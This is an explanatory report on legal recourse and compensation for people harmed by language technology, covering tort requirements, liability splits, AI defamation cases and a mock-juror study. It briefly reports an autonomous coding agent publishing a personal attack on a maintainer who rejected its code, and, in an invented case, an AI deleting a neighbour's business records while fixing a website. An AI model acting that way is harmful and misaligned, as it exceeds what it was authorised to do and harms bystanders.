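# Legal recourse and compensation for people harmed by language technology

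## How does language technology harm people who never used it, and what would recourse mean?

Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, written or spoken. It includes chatbots, machine translation, live captions, the summaries above search results, the voice menus of banks and benefit offices, filters that remove social media posts, and programs that sort job applications before a recruiter reads them. Researchers call the field natural language processing, or NLP.

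Language technology can harm people who never used it, though much of the discussion of its risks starts from the user, who gets a wrong answer or a clumsy translation. A great deal of language is about other people. For example, a recruiter runs a stranger's CV through a screening tool, a police officer pastes somebody's message into a translator, or a landlord looks up a tenant. When the output is wrong, the user often loses nothing, and the error harms someone who never saw it. For that person, recourse means any way to get a decision changed, a statement corrected, a practice stopped or money paid.

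### Direct and indirect stakeholders

The standard way to classify these people comes from the linguists D'Arcy and Bender (2023), who sort people in *Ethics in Linguistics* by their relation to the technology. They borrow from value sensitive design, a method in which designers work out early whose interests a system affects. Direct stakeholders interact with the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it, perhaps without ever using it. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) places queer and non-binary people among the indirect stakeholders of translation software, since a system can misgender them in a text that somebody else is translating.

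The typology divides direct stakeholders by whether they chose the system, and indirect ones by whether the harm lands on an individual or a community. Bender (2024), in *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, gives examples for each position:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct, by choice | Someone buys dictation software that cannot cope with their dialect |
| Direct, not by choice | A virtual agent conducts a screening interview and marks down a candidate who stutters |
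| Indirect, harm to an individual | A machine translation gets a person's words wrong, and police arrest the person |
| Indirect, harm to a community | Disease warnings drawn from social media miss a community whose dialect the software cannot identify |

Bender's full table also includes two groups involved in making the technology: the annotators and crowd workers who label data, and the people whose writing ends up in training sets without their knowledge. Their grievances are about pay, traumatic work and copying without consent. Those are a large separate subject, and the focus here is harm from systems that an organisation already uses on people.

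For compensation, whether a person chose a language system matters more than whether they interacted with it. A job candidate who talks to a virtual interviewer does so only because the employer picked the software. She could not compare products or change the settings, and she usually has no contract with the company that made it. Her position is close to that of someone police arrested over a bad translation. Both are *affected non-users*, meaning people harmed by a language system that somebody else chose to use. The *deployer* is the organisation that chose the system and put it into use, and the *developer* is the organisation that built it. A search company that publishes summaries written by its own system is both.

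Two features of Bender's typology cause problems when lawyers use it. One is that it lists the same rejected CV twice, as harm to an individual and as harm to a community. The screening program has learned to associate typically masculine hobbies with being hired, so one woman loses a job and women in general are put at a disadvantage. Listing both harms is reasonable as a description, but a court will want to know whose loss it is dealing with, and the applicant's lost salary is far easier to plead than the group's disadvantage.

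The category of indirect stakeholders is also too broad. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), in a critique of value sensitive design, points out that in theory every human on the planet could count as an indirect stakeholder of something. Researchers in that tradition have since narrowed the category to people whom a technology "significantly" implicates, which still leaves much to the researcher's discretion. Designers can work with that, but courts need a firmer boundary because somebody has to pay each person with a valid claim.

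### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Harms also differ in what the affected person loses. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) separates allocational from representational harms, a distinction it takes from earlier work on machine learning. An allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

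Automated hiring is an example of allocation. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Rao and colleagues had language models score interview transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. The Indian candidates scored significantly lower because of their style of English, as the models gave higher scores to varied vocabulary and complex sentences of a Western kind. Changing the names to suggest another caste or religion made no difference by itself. The experiment did not follow real vacancies, so it shows how people could lose jobs but not whether anyone has.

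As an example of representational harm, Bender cites Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that online advertisements suggested that people with Black-sounding names had been arrested. An employer who sees such an advertisement may decide not to call an applicant, although the advertisement itself doesn't deny anyone anything. Many researchers justify their interest in stereotypes by pointing to later losses like this. Blodgett and colleagues object, arguing that demeaning a group is harmful in its own right because language is one of the means by which societies keep some groups below others.

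Civil courts tend to favour claims with a measurable loss. A judge can calculate the salary lost with a job, but a demeaning search result about a whole group seldom comes with a figure or an obvious claimant. Even for allocational harms, such as a lost job, research is limited. When Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed any technique for measuring or reducing it. That survey stopped in May 2020 and left out speech. Bhandari's survey of 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias found that the literature still fails to define who is affected, directly or indirectly. A claimant who needs an expert witness to connect a system's behaviour with a lost opportunity may find that few people have studied the connection.

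### Who counts as marginalised

"Marginalised" here covers speakers of minority languages and dialects, migrants, disabled people and the poor. These groups overlap, but statutes treat them very differently. Discrimination law commonly protects disability and ethnic origin by name but rarely poverty, and it protects dialect mostly where a court accepts it as a sign of ethnic origin. The groups are considered together because language systems are more likely to fail them, or because they have fewer alternatives when a system fails.

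These failures follow social rank because differences in language do too. Bender notes that power, rather than anything inherent in a variety of a language, determines whether it counts as standard. Blodgett and colleagues add that beliefs about a way of speaking readily turn into beliefs about the speakers. These beliefs enter software through the people who prepare its data. The survey describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators labelled tweets for offensiveness. Those whom the researchers had first alerted to dialect differences were significantly less likely to mark features of African-American English as offensive. A filter trained on labels from annotators who weren't alerted will remove harmless posts by Black Americans, at a scale no individual moderator could reach. Speech recognition also has higher error rates for some dialects.

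Markl (2025) treats the design and deployment of language technologies as a form of language policy, with material as well as ideological effects. This view seems useful because a bank that replaces its telephone staff with a voice agent is deciding which accents customers can use to access their accounts by phone, even if nobody involved thought of it as a decision about language.

Migrants depend on translation when officials make decisions about them. A person with a stutter may have to get past a virtual agent to reach an emergency line. Poor people are at risk mainly because they have few alternatives, since there is only one benefit office and few landlords accept tenants with low incomes. They are also the least able to pay a lawyer.

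### What a civil claim needs

In a civil claim, one party asks a court for a remedy against another. Most claims by affected non-users fall under tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Requirements differ by country and type of claim, but a claimant generally needs standing, a duty or protected right, a breach or defect, causation, recognised damage and a remedy.

In an invented case, a woman in Leeds applies for a flat. The letting agent searches for her name online and reads in the AI summary at the top of the page that she has a conviction for fraud. The conviction belongs to another woman with the same name. The agent lets the flat to the next applicant, and the first woman spends four months in a place that costs £250 a month more.

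*Standing* is the right to bring a claim, and it usually requires a personal and concrete injury. In England, a woman suing over her own lost tenancy would easily meet this requirement. In US federal courts it can decide the case, as it did in a dispute that began well before AI summaries. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' names with a government list of people businesses may not deal with. If a Joe Smith was on the list, the company flagged every Joe Smith, according to *Grokking the Supreme Court’s TransUnion Decision* on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2011 a California car dealer told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy on credit because he was on a terrorist list. Ramirez brought a class action, suing on behalf of 8,185 people with false flags in their files.

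A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021 by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* page. The Court found that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had suffered a concrete harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021). The other 6,332 had the same false flag but no standing to seek damages for it. The woman in Leeds would be more like the 1,853, because the agent read the summary and acted on it. If she had found the summary before anyone else saw it, she would be much more like the 6,332.

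Next she needs a *duty* that the defendant owed her, or a *right* that the law protects against everyone. Such rights include reputation and freedom from discrimination. The latter can extend to a neutral rule or tool that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, which US law calls disparate impact and EU law indirect discrimination. A duty of care is less certain. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that a system may involve a data supplier, a model developer, a software firm and a deployer in turn, and that the duties each owes to a stranger at the end of the chain are unclear. Courts look at how close a defendant stood to the victim and how far it could have prevented the harm. The letting agent was close to the woman but had no control over how the summary was produced, while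 the search company had that control but was not close to her.

The third requirement is a breach or a defect, depending on whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. *Negligence* makes a defendant liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The woman would have to show, for instance, that the search company knew its summaries merged people with the same name and did too little about it, or that the agent should have checked before turning her away. *Strict liability* does not depend on carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the claimant in a US product liability case generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury.

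The Law Commission illustrates the difference between negligence and strict liability with a household robot that injures an infant, although its makers tested it exhaustively and followed every standard. Some injury of that sort was foreseeable, but the makers took every reasonable precaution, so they breached no duty and the family recovers nothing in negligence. Under strict liability, those precautions would not by themselves defeat the claim, and the dispute would be about whether the robot was defective. Whether a search summary is a "product" at all is a separate question.

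*Causation* usually starts from a "but for" test: would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? The woman would first have to show that the false summary led to the refusal, which fails if the agent would have chosen the other applicant anyway because of their income. She would also have to show that the company's carelessness led to the false summary. This is difficult because language models are opaque. She would need to prove that proper care would have kept the two women apart, when perhaps nobody can say why the model merged them. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, which is easier to show than it sounds. Confusing people who share a name is a very predictable error, and the Law Commission notes that even a very small risk can qualify and that the exact mechanism need not be predictable.

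English lawyers disagree somewhat about how serious the causation problem is. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker (2026), who sat on the statement's expert group, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it concluded existing law can handle such claims, partly because judges may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage when the "but for" test is too strict. The Law Gazette's coverage gave more prominence to the statement's warning that "liability gaps" may open where autonomous systems make the decisions. Very few cases have reached the courts, so the view that existing law can handle these claims remains largely untested. The Law Commission adds that a gap is not automatically a fault, since plenty of harm that humans do to one another also goes uncompensated.

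The woman must also have suffered *damage* of a kind that the law recognises. She has lost £1,000 in extra rent. Lawyers call this *pure economic loss* because it does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and negligence law often refuses to compensate it. Her distress and damaged reputation are *non-material damage*, harm without a market price, which only some kinds of claim cover. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. This fairly cautious proposal for changing the law might not cover an innocent confusion between two women with the same name. Claims based on reputation largely avoid these limits on what counts as damage, which is one reason people in her position tend to try defamation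 first.

The *remedy* comes last. *Damages* are money that the court orders one party to pay another for harm suffered. An *injunction* is an order to do or stop doing something, such as removing the false summary, and the claimant receives no money from it. She may want both, but neither will get her the flat, because another tenant has had it since the day she lost it.

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a Google AI Overview that described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac told reporters that the system had confused him with another man of the same name, according to mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Cancels Show After AI Claims He’s a Sex Offender* (2025). He sued Google in an Ontario court in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million, CKOM reported. He argues in part that Google is liable for the "foreseeable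 republication" of what its system produced, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*.

MacIsaac knew why he had lost the booking because the organisers confronted him with the summary. The woman in Leeds would probably never learn why she was refused, since a letting agent has little reason to explain. An applicant who hears only that the flat is taken does not know that she has a claim.

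She could also complain to a regulator, if she knew about the matter. A data protection authority, for example, can investigate without charging her, demand documents she could not obtain alone, order a correction and impose a fine. But it chooses which complaints to pursue, and it acts for the public, not as her lawyer. Fines normally go to the state, so even if the authority fined the search company £1 million, she would have to bring her own claim to recover her £1,000, unless the authority could also order compensation.

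## Who could claim, and who would have to pay?

MacIsaac had an obvious defendant because Google both built the system that mislabelled him and published its output. Most people harmed by a language system could sue several parties, and their chances against each depend on how they came into contact with the system.

| Claimant | Likely defendants | Usual basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The company that sold the service and runs its chatbot | Contract, consumer law, careless misstatement |
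| Other user | The developer, or an employer or public body that made them use the system | Defective product or negligence, subject to any terms they accepted |
| Affected non-user | The deployer, the developer, the person who prompted the system, or the state if a public body used it | Tort, discrimination law, data protection law |
| Bereaved family | The developer, and sometimes whoever caused the death | Wrongful death, on behalf of the dead person or for the relatives' own loss |
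| Association | Any of these, where the law gives it standing | An order to stop a practice, less often money for the people affected |

A bereaved family may sue over the death of a user or of someone who never used the system. In Connecticut, Suzanne Adams was killed by her son, a ChatGPT user. Her estate is suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot led her son to see her as a threat to his life (Fortune, 2025).

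The person who prompted the system is easy to overlook. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a software maintainer who rejected code from an autonomous coding agent in February 2026. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had given it wide freedom to contribute code and to blog, and reportedly did not review the post. That operator is a possible defendant, along with whoever built the agent.

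Public authorities can be defendants or claimants. Police who arrest someone because of a bad translation may be held liable. In one week of October 2026, eight US state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought claims against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### A customer misled by an airline's chatbot

A customer with a contract has the strongest claim of anyone in the table. A seller that breaks a promise generally owes compensation whether or not it was careless, and the customer can recover purely financial losses, which negligence law often excludes. Consumer statutes add rights that a seller cannot remove in the small print. A customer who sues in tort can also use their relationship with the seller to establish a duty of care, as in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

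Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day Moffatt, in Vancouver, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November and spent much of the winter emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the link led to the correct policy.

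Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer, and the tribunal decided it on written evidence. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because they were service provider and consumer. Without looking into how the chatbot worked, he found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate and could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

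Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada's defence based on the terms of its tariff also failed, because the company never produced the relevant text.

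The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The award was slightly too low because the decision contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both in the airline's favour.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list of private lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm note, adds that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Yet more than two years later, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treated it as the case that defined companies' legal exposure. The facts strongly favoured the claimant, a paying customer with a screenshot from the defendant's own website and a loss easily calculated from two tickets.

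### Without a contract

A non-user has bought nothing from the company, so a court cannot infer a duty from a purchase, and companies readily dispute that they owe a duty to strangers. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That case is harder than most because it involves a third person's crime, but a developer can make much the same argument about anyone outside the conversation.

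Non-users rarely have records either. Moffatt could save the chatbot's answer because it appeared on Moffatt's own screen. Adams's estate has only the publicly available conversations, which include no specific discussion of killing her. In its lawsuit, the estate accuses OpenAI of declining to hand over the full history. Yao wants courts to treat the interaction log as the main evidence of who authorised what. That would be sensible, but the company or the user usually holds the log. A court can order disclosure once a case is under way, but a claimant needs some facts to get that far.

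Families of users can also have trouble getting records from a company. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death, told US lawmakers that the company had withheld his last messages as trade secrets, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*.

People who have no contract with a company have the advantage of not being bound by its contractual limits on claims. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and individual claims can still go to a small claims court. Otherwise, users give up jury trials and class actions. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid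 in the previous 12 months.

Such a cap can be tiny compared with the harm. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), a mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee that her autistic son had harmed himself and needed psychiatric hospital care after months of using Character.AI. She had sued the company, its founders and Google. Character.AI argued that a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 required arbitration and limited the company's liability to $100. She had not accepted the contract herself, but the company could invoke her son's agreement because she was suing on his behalf. Adams's estate has an advantage here because it is suing for the person killed, not the person who used ChatGPT.

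In practice, though, it is quite hard to avoid having a contract with a large technology company. Jeffery Battle of Maryland alleged that Microsoft's Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. His complaint was about what searches returned about him, so he was an affected non-user in the ordinary sense. But he had held a Microsoft account since December 2003. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent his claims to arbitration because the account terms covered any dispute "concerning the Services", which included Bing and Copilot.

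Battle sued in July 2023 and, according to Microsoft, clicked a button accepting updated terms that October, while his lawsuit was under way. He was representing himself and did not engage with the company's legal arguments, so a better-prepared claimant might do better. Still, anyone who wants to sue a company over its AI should first check whether they have an account with it.

### Dividing the fault

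An AI system cannot be the defendant. It is not a legal person, so it has no money and cannot obey a court order. A company therefore benefits greatly if it can persuade a court that the system acted on its own. California limits this argument through AB 316, which, as Yao explains, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. The law does not settle how much each of them must pay.

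American states use several rules to divide a loss when more than one party is at fault, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate them with a loss of $100,000. If the victim is partly at fault, *comparative negligence* reduces the compensation by the victim's share of fault, while *contributory negligence* rules out any compensation. If several defendants are at fault, *several liability* makes each pay only its own share. *Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the full amount due from any one defendant, which can then pursue the others for their shares.

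Suppose a jury puts 10% of the fault on the victim, 20% on the deployer and 70% on the user who prompted the system:

| Rules | Both defendants can pay | The user has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence, with either form of liability | $0 | $0 |

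If both the user and the deployer can pay, the victim recovers the same amount under several or joint liability. If the user has no money, the victim recovers $70,000 more under joint liability, because the deployer, rather than the victim, bears the user's unpaid share.

Contributory negligence doesn't limit a blameless victim's claim, and many non-users are blameless because they had no opportunity to be careless. But the amount they recover can still depend on whether liability is several or joint and several. If a victim loses $100,000, and the deployer is 30% at fault and a penniless user 70%, the victim receives $30,000 under several liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability.

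Many states use compromises with a fault threshold. Under one common version, a victim with a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000 if 49% at fault, but nothing if 50% at fault. Under another, a deployer owes only its own share unless it bears at least 51% of the fault, in which case it can owe everything due to the victim. One percentage point can therefore decide who bears about half the loss, although juries cannot measure fault precisely.

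### Where jurors put the AI's share

The AI system appears nowhere in these calculations, but jurors may still think that it was partly to blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an online experiment with 199 American participants, who acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim lost $100,000 through an AI system that someone else had used:

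- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software and shares the recordings, and a scammer uses one to extract money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man passes on an AI diet plan to a friend and adds his own advice to fast, which damages the friend's kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the author loses his book deal.
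- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from a server they share.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third, participants learned some of the rules above and repeated the task with a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars.

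Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, which the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm. A tendency to attribute thoughts or feelings to AI was at most weakly linked to blaming it. Some participants simply thought the system had acted carelessly. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

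Three participants started from the same division in the manuscript case, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. When the AI was excluded, they redivided the total differently. The first moved the AI's 15% to the company. The second scaled up the other three shares proportionally, which took the victim to 12%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. Under comparative negligence, the third participant's change would reduce the most the victim could recover from $90,000 to $75,000, although the facts were the same.

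Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should absorb the AI's entire share. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. The second treats proportional scaling as neutral. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%, and the victim took some of it in 13. The first measure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its system does, which is the point in dispute. The second seems to be better evidence that jurors treat victims and users worse once they can no longer blame the AI.

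Participants were also much better at ranking the parties by fault than at assigning them shares of it. In 84% of comparisons, a party with more ability or obligation to prevent the harm received at least as much fault as one with less. But two parties with the same causal role, obligations and abilities received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, which is worrying for a rule whose outcome changes abruptly at 50%.

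The proposed remedy would make those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable when they unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. In 24% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, blame shifted to the victim alone. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some environmental harms.

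The experiment found little support for the objection that jurors would invent fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Participants who had learned a rule with a threshold moved the company's share of fault across it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not learned one. Those who crossed the threshold tended not to mention the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that it had assured users their data was safe, though nothing in the case description suggested this. The estimated effect of joint and several liability itself was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible.

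The participants were not much like a jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of online studies, and 94 people dropped out. They read one paragraph per case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not deliberate with other jurors. No group repeated its first answers with the AI still on the list, so some of the apparent leakage may be ordinary inconsistency, although participants could see their earlier answers. In England and most of Europe, a judge would usually decide these questions anyway.

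### Developer or deployer?

The company in the experiment both built and deployed the system. Often one company builds a system and another deploys it, and an injured person needs to know which one to pursue.

The argument for making the deployer pay is that the deployer decided to use the system on people. A recruiter can choose which tool to buy, what the tool may decide and whether a person checks the result. It is also the organisation that the rejected applicant knows about. Nguyen and colleagues set out an analogy with employment, where an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. If companies were not liable for software in the same way, they could reduce their liability by replacing staff with it. The strongest objection is that an employer can question and retrain its employees, whereas a small recruiter cannot inspect a language model or correct what it has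 learned. The recruiter may test the tool carefully and still miss the fault.

The main reason to make a developer pay is that it can correct the fault once for all its customers. It can also spread the cost. In a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and distribute the expense among the public as a cost of doing business. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning fits most AI companies. The developer's best reply is that it doesn't know how customers will use a general-purpose system, and may have prohibited the use that caused the harm. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, forbid using output about a person to make decisions on employment, housing or credit, so a landlord who rejects a tenant based on a ChatGPT answer has broken them.

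That reply is stronger for a strange misuse than for an everyday one. Some scholars argue that developers can foresee general kinds of failure even if they can't predict a particular output. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide the fault. He would look for the point at which the system departed from what its user had authorised. If an agent exceeds that authority on its own, Yao compares it to an employee on an unauthorised errand and also draws on product liability, which tends to place responsibility on the developer.

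The simplest arrangement for the victim is to claim the full amount from either the developer or the deployer and leave the two companies to settle how to share it. Colorado took a different approach to discrimination claims in a 2026 law that assigns developers and deployers each a share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues see the split as mostly a matter for the companies' contracts, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate, but small deployers may not be able to. OpenAI's consumer terms require any business that uses the service under them to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims arising out of that use. A recruiter with six employees who accepts those terms without negotiating could end up paying for a fault that only the developer could have fixed.

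## When can someone sue over a false statement generated by AI?

When a search company's own system writes a false summary, the dispute is about whether the company is liable at all. The company is both the developer and the deployer, so fault doesn't have to be divided between the two. People and businesses usually sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage their reputation.

In the United States, a claimant has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and harmed their reputation, according to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Judges developed these requirements for human authors, and AI companies have contested nearly all of them. The companies seldom dispute falsity, because so many of the AI-generated accusations are plainly invented.

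| Case | Claimant | Accusation in the generated text | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Radio host | Embezzled from a gun-rights foundation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Conservative activist | Took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist | Sexual assault and other crimes | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
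| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Solar company | Deceived customers, leading to a lawsuit by the state | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Author and television producer | Serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the claim survived in September 2026 |
| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | Fiddler | Convicted sex offender | He withdrew the claim in July 2026 |
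| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Publishing house and its subsidiary | Tricked customers into subscriptions | Interim injunction in May 2026 |

No court has awarded damages in any of these cases. The claimants in the table are all businesses or people with a public profile, and none is a rejected tenant or job applicant. They tend to have good lawyers. Three firms represent Robby Starbuck, according to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). However, Jeffery Battle, whose similar claim against Microsoft went to arbitration, had no lawyer.

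### A reader other than the claimant

Lawyers call it *publication* when a statement reaches at least one person other than the person it is about. Quinn Emanuel notes that one chatbot user is enough if the court regards the company, not the user who typed the prompt, as the speaker. Someone who asks a chatbot about herself and gets a false answer has no claim until another person sees something similar.

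Proving that another person saw the statement can be difficult, because the same search may produce different text a week later. In a Munich case, Google disputed that the summaries had appeared at all (LG München I, 2026). The publishers satisfied the court with emails that had the summaries attached and a printout of a results page. In Delaware, Google argued that no identifiable audience had relied on its chatbots' answers about Starbuck. He points to a "mom's group" that used them when deciding whether to support his business ventures.

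Anyone who repeats a generated falsehood publishes it again and may be liable too. For example, a letting agent could be liable for telling a landlord that an applicant has a conviction when the AI made it up. Quinn Emanuel suggests that fault may be easier to prove against people who repeat a falsehood than against AI companies, because the log of prompts and answers can show that the person had reason to doubt it.

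The statement must also be about the claimant. Text that confuses two people can meet this requirement, even if every detail is true of one or the other. Bing's text about Battle described his work as an aerospace educator, then used the word "however" to introduce the prison sentence of the terrorist with a similar name. A falsehood about a whole community is much harder to sue over because it usually doesn't identify any particular member.

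### A statement of fact

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the only American case in the table that a court has decided after both sides gathered evidence, and the claimant lost. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation. The answer named Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, as a defendant accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

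The court at first refused to dismiss Walters's claim, without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover damages.

On the first ground, the judge relied heavily on what this reader, Riehl, knew. ChatGPT's output included warnings that it could not open the linked document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms also included a warning about inaccurate answers. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, had a copy of the real complaint, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue.

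A letting agent who searches for a tenant's name has no original document to check and may never have noticed an AI error before. The ruling therefore gives OpenAI a good defence against claims over what sceptical journalists read, but it gives much weaker support to a search company whose summaries reach the general public.

### Fault

Under American law, a private person suing over a false statement generally has to show negligence, while a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A language model has no knowledge or doubts in the ordinary sense, and its developer usually learns of a particular statement only when somebody complains.

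Walters argued that releasing software known to make things up was enough to prove fault. Judge Cason rejected this under both standards, relying partly on expert evidence of OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. This part of the ruling is more worrying for affected non-users than the part about Riehl, because it applies no matter who read the statement. If ordinary industry precautions count as reasonable care, people harmed by the remaining errors get no compensation, however convincing the false statement was.

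Claimants have told companies about false statements and sued if the statements continued. Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Meta about its chatbot's false statements. Meta settled, and reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. But Quinn Emanuel points out that courts normally assess fault at the moment of publication, so a later failure to correct a statement may not count as fault.

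That difficulty seems smaller for a system that writes a new answer each time. If a company knows an accusation is false and its system repeats it, the second answer is a new publication made with that knowledge. James Keene's case against Google, in a federal court in Illinois, may test this. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained twice that month, and he says Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview again said he was serving life.

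The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is public only in connection with certain events, so he has to prove actual malice. The repeated claim about a life sentence is probably his best evidence of it. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, also covers Overviews from July and September 2026 that called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google would not necessarily have known from his earlier complaints about the murder claim that these descriptions were false too.

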